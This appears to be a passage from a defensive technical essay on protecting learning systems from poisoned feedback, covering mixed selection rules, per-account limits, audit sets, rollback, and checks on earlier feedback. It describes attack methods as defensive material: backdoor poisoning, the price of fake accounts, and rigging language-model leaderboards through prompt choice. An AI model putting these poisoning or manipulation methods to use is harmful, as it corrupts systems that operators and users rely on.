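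The table compares the rules' average performance over ten trials at telling handwritten fives from sixes. The study presents its error rates as graphs, so the order of the rules is clearer than the size of the differences.

| Selection rule | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | Best | Worst |
| Mixtures, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | All about equally good | Better as p rises, with fast and steady learning at 0.75 |
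| Expected utility only | Fastest at first, then settles on a worse line | The same |
| Random only | Poor | Good |

The mixtures needed more computation, but not significantly more labels, to learn well. With 190 unlabelled cases and two possible labels, choosing one case by expected utility takes 380 rounds of retraining. With 100,000 events it would take 200,000 rounds, so a busy filter would probably have to choose cases at random instead.

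The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker always added the candidate with the lowest expected utility, while the defence used the same formula to look for the highest. An attacker who knew about the mixture could design some cases for each half.

### How many reviews the attacker still gets

Suppose 100,000 events arrive in a day and reviewers can check 100. An attacker sent 600 of the events, and the filter is less sure about these than about any others. Under pure uncertainty sampling, all 100 reviews go to the attacker's events. If the system chooses 50 cases by uncertainty and then 50 at random from the rest, the attacker can expect

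50 + 50 × (550/99,950) ≈ 50.3

| Share of reviews chosen at random | Reviews that go to the attacker's events |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 50.3 |
| 75% | 25.4 |
| 90% | 10.5 |
| 100% | 0.6 |

The attacker sent 0.6% of the events, so even under the half-and-half rule, their share of the labeled cases is over 80 times their share of the events. Inverse-probability weighting would bring their share of the training weight back to 0.6%, but each randomly chosen label would then count about 2,000 times as much as one chosen by uncertainty.

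Mixing in random cases also does little against an attacker who needs only a few labels. In the backdoor experiments of Zhi and colleagues, the altered images made up 0.5% of the pool and each round of labelling covered 1%. Even if half of each round had been random images, the other half could have held every altered image. Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing randomly between several selection rules or combining them, but they did not test either.

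### What random review misses

Random review is poor at finding rare threats. Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 events belong to a new kind of fraud and are spread evenly through the 100 events that uncertainty sampling ranks highest. With no attacker, reviewers would see all 20 under pure uncertainty sampling and about ten under the half-and-half rule. With 100 random reviews a day, they would see one every 50 days on average.

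If the attacker's 600 events then fill every review slot assigned by uncertainty, only the 50 random reviews can find the new fraud, at a rate of one case every 100 days. The mixed rule therefore limits what the attacker can teach the filter, but it barely helps reviewers find the fraud that those events crowd out. Miller and colleagues kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet.

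Another option is to choose varied cases. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, sorted unlabelled images into clusters and picked the images in each cluster least like anything already labelled. They also trained on artificially altered copies of the labelled images. On a small set of airplane and frog photos, with no attack, their method needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186.

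Under a correct-label attack, the method was about as accurate as random selection, again using about half the labels. But this attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen image, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the attack worked. The researchers did not compare their method with uncertainty sampling. An attacker could presumably get inputs selected by this method too, by sending ones that look unlike anything in the training data.

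### Limits on each source

An operator can limit how many reviews, or how much training weight, any one source receives. In the example above, a limit of one review per account per day would allow an attacker with one account only one place in the day's reviews. An attacker with 50 accounts could still take every place reserved for uncertain cases.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for the cost of getting round such limits. The study concerns Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. Leaving out a fixed cost for learning to recognise the anonymous models, an attack costs

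⌈N/m⌉ · a + N · b

where N is the number of votes or other actions the attacker needs, m is the limit per account, a is the price of an account and b is the cost of each action. The brackets mean rounding up.

Fake accounts can be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, the phone verification needed to open one cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID.

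Suppose an attacker wants to submit 200 hostile ratings to a chatbot. With a limit of one rating per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts, costing $52 at the US price or $986 at the Japanese one. With a limit of ten, the attacker would need only 20 accounts, costing $5.20 at the US price. These figures cover only phone verification, which can fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one supplier and over 90% with another. A service that also requires a payment card would cost more to attack.

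Organised groups can run far more than 200 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The companies weren't trying to poison the models, but the same accounts could have submitted ratings. Some of the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. An operator who can spot these links can apply one limit to the whole group.

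A strict limit also affects ordinary users. The Chatbot Arena study suggests setting it at a level typical of normal use, such as the median, but that could restrict up to half of legitimate users. Bursztein suggests the gentler alternative of giving each further example from a user less weight. If the second counts as a half, the third as a third and so on, 1,000 examples from one account count as only about 7.5, but 1,000 examples from 1,000 accounts still count in full. Bursztein also warns that widespread rate limits are a major reason criminals buy and sell accounts and IP addresses.

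Looking for suspicious behaviour helps less when the attacker acts like everyone else. In simulations of Chatbot Arena, the defender could identify attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent, but attackers who instead followed the public ranking easily escaped detection. According to the study, defenders can make an attack more expensive but could hardly stop someone with enough money to hire many real users.

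### An audit set kept out of training

Operators can draw an audit set of events at random, have reviewers label them, and use the labels only to evaluate each new version of the system. Attackers then can't gain extra influence over the evaluation by sending events that the selection rule favours. If they send 0.6% of the stream, they can expect about six of the events in an audit set of 1,000 to be theirs.

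A team that reserves ten of its 100 daily reviews for a random audit set would need 100 days to collect 1,000 cases, and by then the earliest might be out of date. The set also measures overall accuracy better than accuracy on a small group. If the attack affects a region with 300 of the 100,000 daily events, the set contains about three cases from that region. Even if the new version gets all three wrong, its measured error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

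An audit set may not reveal a backdoor. Zhi and colleagues found that their poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary images as models trained without an attack, so an audit set would reveal the backdoor only if it happened to include inputs with the trigger.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* explains that a drop in accuracy can reveal poisoned data if the operator has some data known to be clean. A random sample of the current stream is not known to be clean, because it can include the attacker's events. In the dilution example, the sample would include the attacker's harmless events, so it would confirm that only 10% of the region's events were harmful.

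Attackers can distort a language-model ranking by choosing the prompts, even when every vote is honest. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attackers who choose prompts that suit a particular model and then vote for whichever answer is better. Using about 100,000 real votes, they added as many as 10,000 comparisons in each model's best language. Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place, and as few as 500 added comparisons could change a model's rank. Prompts grouped by features such as creativity or mathematics moved models by up to 14 places, so checking language alone would not be enough.

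Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They worked out a version of this mathematically but did not test it. Equal weights would limit the effect of a large attack on any one group but give each vote in a small group more influence. Suppose there are 100,000 votes, grouped by language into 40 groups, and 100 of the votes are in Hungarian. An attacker who adds 10,000 Hungarian votes would have about 9% of the weight in the ranking without grouping and 2.5% with it. But an attacker who adds 900 would have 0.9% without grouping and 2.25% with it.

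### Delayed updates and rollback

A delay gives operators time to test a new version and makes it harder for attackers to learn which of their inputs had an effect. Bursztein recommends having controls ready to slow or stop processing while engineers investigate a problem.

Lin and colleagues built such a check into their method. After each round of labelling, they test the new model on a labelled set that the attacker cannot see. If accuracy has fallen by more than a fixed amount, three other people relabel the new cases, and the system discards any case on which they disagree.

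They tested this against false labels. One of 11 labellers always called airplanes frogs, and the other ten made mistakes 5% of the time. The full method, including its selection rule, reached 89% accuracy with about a third of the data. With random selection and no such check, accuracy stayed around 50%. That is surprisingly low if the labellers shared the work evenly, because the dishonest one would have labelled only about one airplane in 11.

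Relabelling takes many reviews and loses some good data. If each of the three reviewers is right 95% of the time, all three are right about 86% of the time, so the system would discard around 14% of the clean cases it rechecks. Relabelling also wouldn't stop a correct-label attack, because honest reviewers would confirm the labels.

A gradual attack could also pass this test, because the test compares each model only with the one before. If the system allows accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point per update, an attacker who causes a drop of 0.9 points each time could lower accuracy by nine points in ten updates without triggering a check. Comparing each new model with a much older version as well would catch this, although the older version might be a poor baseline if the stream has changed.

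Rollback works only if someone notices the problem. With dilution, the losses begin only after the update. Restoring the old filter would stop the losses, but the attacker's harmless events would still be in the training data, and the next version could learn the same rule. Operators therefore need a record of which cases went into each version so they can set the suspicious ones aside.

While an update is on hold, the filter keeps missing threats that reviewers have already identified. Fraud teams can block the most urgent ones with temporary hand-written rules.

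### Checking earlier feedback

Some reviews can be used to check feedback the system has already received. The clearest theory of how much checking is enough comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions and sees a reward only for the one it takes. For example, a website might try several page layouts and count the clicks on each. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action.

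*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can change each reward before the learner sees it. To promote one action, the attacker sets the reward for every other action to zero. An efficient learner soon stops trying those other actions, so the attacker has to change only about log T rewards over T rounds.

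The learner can pay to see the true reward in any round. In the simplest defence, it checks every reward until it has identified the best action with at most a 1/T chance of error. It then repeats that action and ignores all later rewards, so the attacker can no longer influence it. With two actions, the number of checks is of order

log T / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. If one layout gets clicks from 60% of visitors and the other from 50%, then over a million visits this comes to about 1,400 checks, ignoring constants. Rangi and colleagues proved that the number of checks has to grow roughly as log T for any learner that recovers fully.

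With a fixed budget of B checks, the learner may run out before it can tell two similar actions apart. If the attacker can change any number of rewards, regret can then be as high as order T√(K/B), where K is the number of actions. The researchers' method for fixed budgets does better if the attacker can make only a limited total change C to the rewards and must decide on each change before seeing which action the learner takes. Its extra regret, apart from constants, logarithms and the number of actions, is at most

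min(C, T/√B)

For a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many checks.

These results assume that every check reveals the truth, that the best action never changes, and that the attacker falsifies feedback, as spammers do when they vote "not spam" on their own mail. Checking would not help against an attacker who instead sends harmless events that reviewers label correctly.

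*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies paid checking for a small language model that learns arithmetic. Each question comes with a classmate's suggested answer, which is right only 30% of the time. Half of the free reward depends on an estimate of whether the model's answer is right, and half on whether it matches the suggestion. When the suggestion is wrong, copying it earns at least 0.5 and the right answer earns at most 0.5, so the free reward never scores the right answer above the copied one, whereas a paid check by a program does.

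If 5% of stored ratings are false, a person who checks ten at random each day would find only one false rating every two days on average. Checking the most influential ratings first might work better, but an attacker could try to make false ratings look unimportant.

### Which controls address which attacks

The table sets the five controls against the four ways an outsider can influence learning. "Tested" means that an entry is based on an experiment, "proved" that it is based on a mathematical result, and "inferred" that it follows from how the control works.

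| Control | Changing the mix of the stream | Getting chosen cases reviewed | Keeping cases from review | Taking up the review budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed selection | No protection (inferred) | Less damage to small classifiers (tested) | Small chance of finding hidden cases (inferred) | Protects the random share (inferred) |
| Limits per source | Higher cost for the attacker (inferred) | Higher cost for the attacker (inferred) | No protection (inferred) | Higher cost for the attacker (inferred) |
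| Random audit set | Misses dilution (inferred) | Ordinary accuracy did not reveal a backdoor (tested) | Finds common errors slowly (inferred) | Protects the labels used for evaluation (inferred) |
| Delay and rollback | Prevents runaway drift in a centroid detector (proved) | Limits how long the damage lasts, if someone notices (inferred) | May prolong the damage (inferred) | Time to clear a short flood (inferred) |
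| Checking earlier feedback | No protection if labels are correct (inferred) | No protection if labels are correct (inferred) | Helps only if reviewers also check default labels (inferred) | Leaves fewer reviews for new cases (inferred) |

### An agent that learns from operators' corrections

No study has tested these controls together on an agent that learns from operators' corrections, so the following design is an inference from evidence on other systems. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 10,000 episodes a day and operators can review 100. The agent turns each correction into a general rule and stores it for later episodes.

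The operators could divide their reviews like this:

| Daily reviews | How the system chooses them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Episodes where the agent was least sure |
| 30 | Random episodes, for learning |
| 10 | Random episodes, for the audit set only |
| 10 | Earlier corrections and the rules based on them |

The limit per source should apply to the customer who made the request, because the operator who wrote the correction may be honest. If each customer can supply only one of the 50 cases chosen by uncertainty, an attacker needs 50 accounts to supply them all. Getting that many accounts would be easy on a public service that requires only a phone number, but much harder on a company's internal system, where every user is an employee.

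Limits on training weight are less useful here, because a single episode can produce a rule that applies to everyone. The system could instead require supporting episodes from several unrelated customers before making a rule permanent. That would slow learning about rare but serious problems, so an operator could approve an urgent rule that expires after a few days unless further cases support it.

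New rules could first run in the background for a day while the system records which actions they would have changed. Operators could then look for legitimate requests that a rule would have blocked, and breadth tests could cover requests that didn't arrive that day. If a rule turns out to be wrong, operators would have to delete it and any rules the agent derived from it. They would also need a record of the episodes it affected, since the agent may have learned from those too.

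The ten reviews of earlier corrections should check the stored rule as well as the original verdict, since a correct verdict can still lead to a rule that is too broad. A second operator could read the episode without seeing the rule, write down when the correction should apply, and then compare that answer with the rule.
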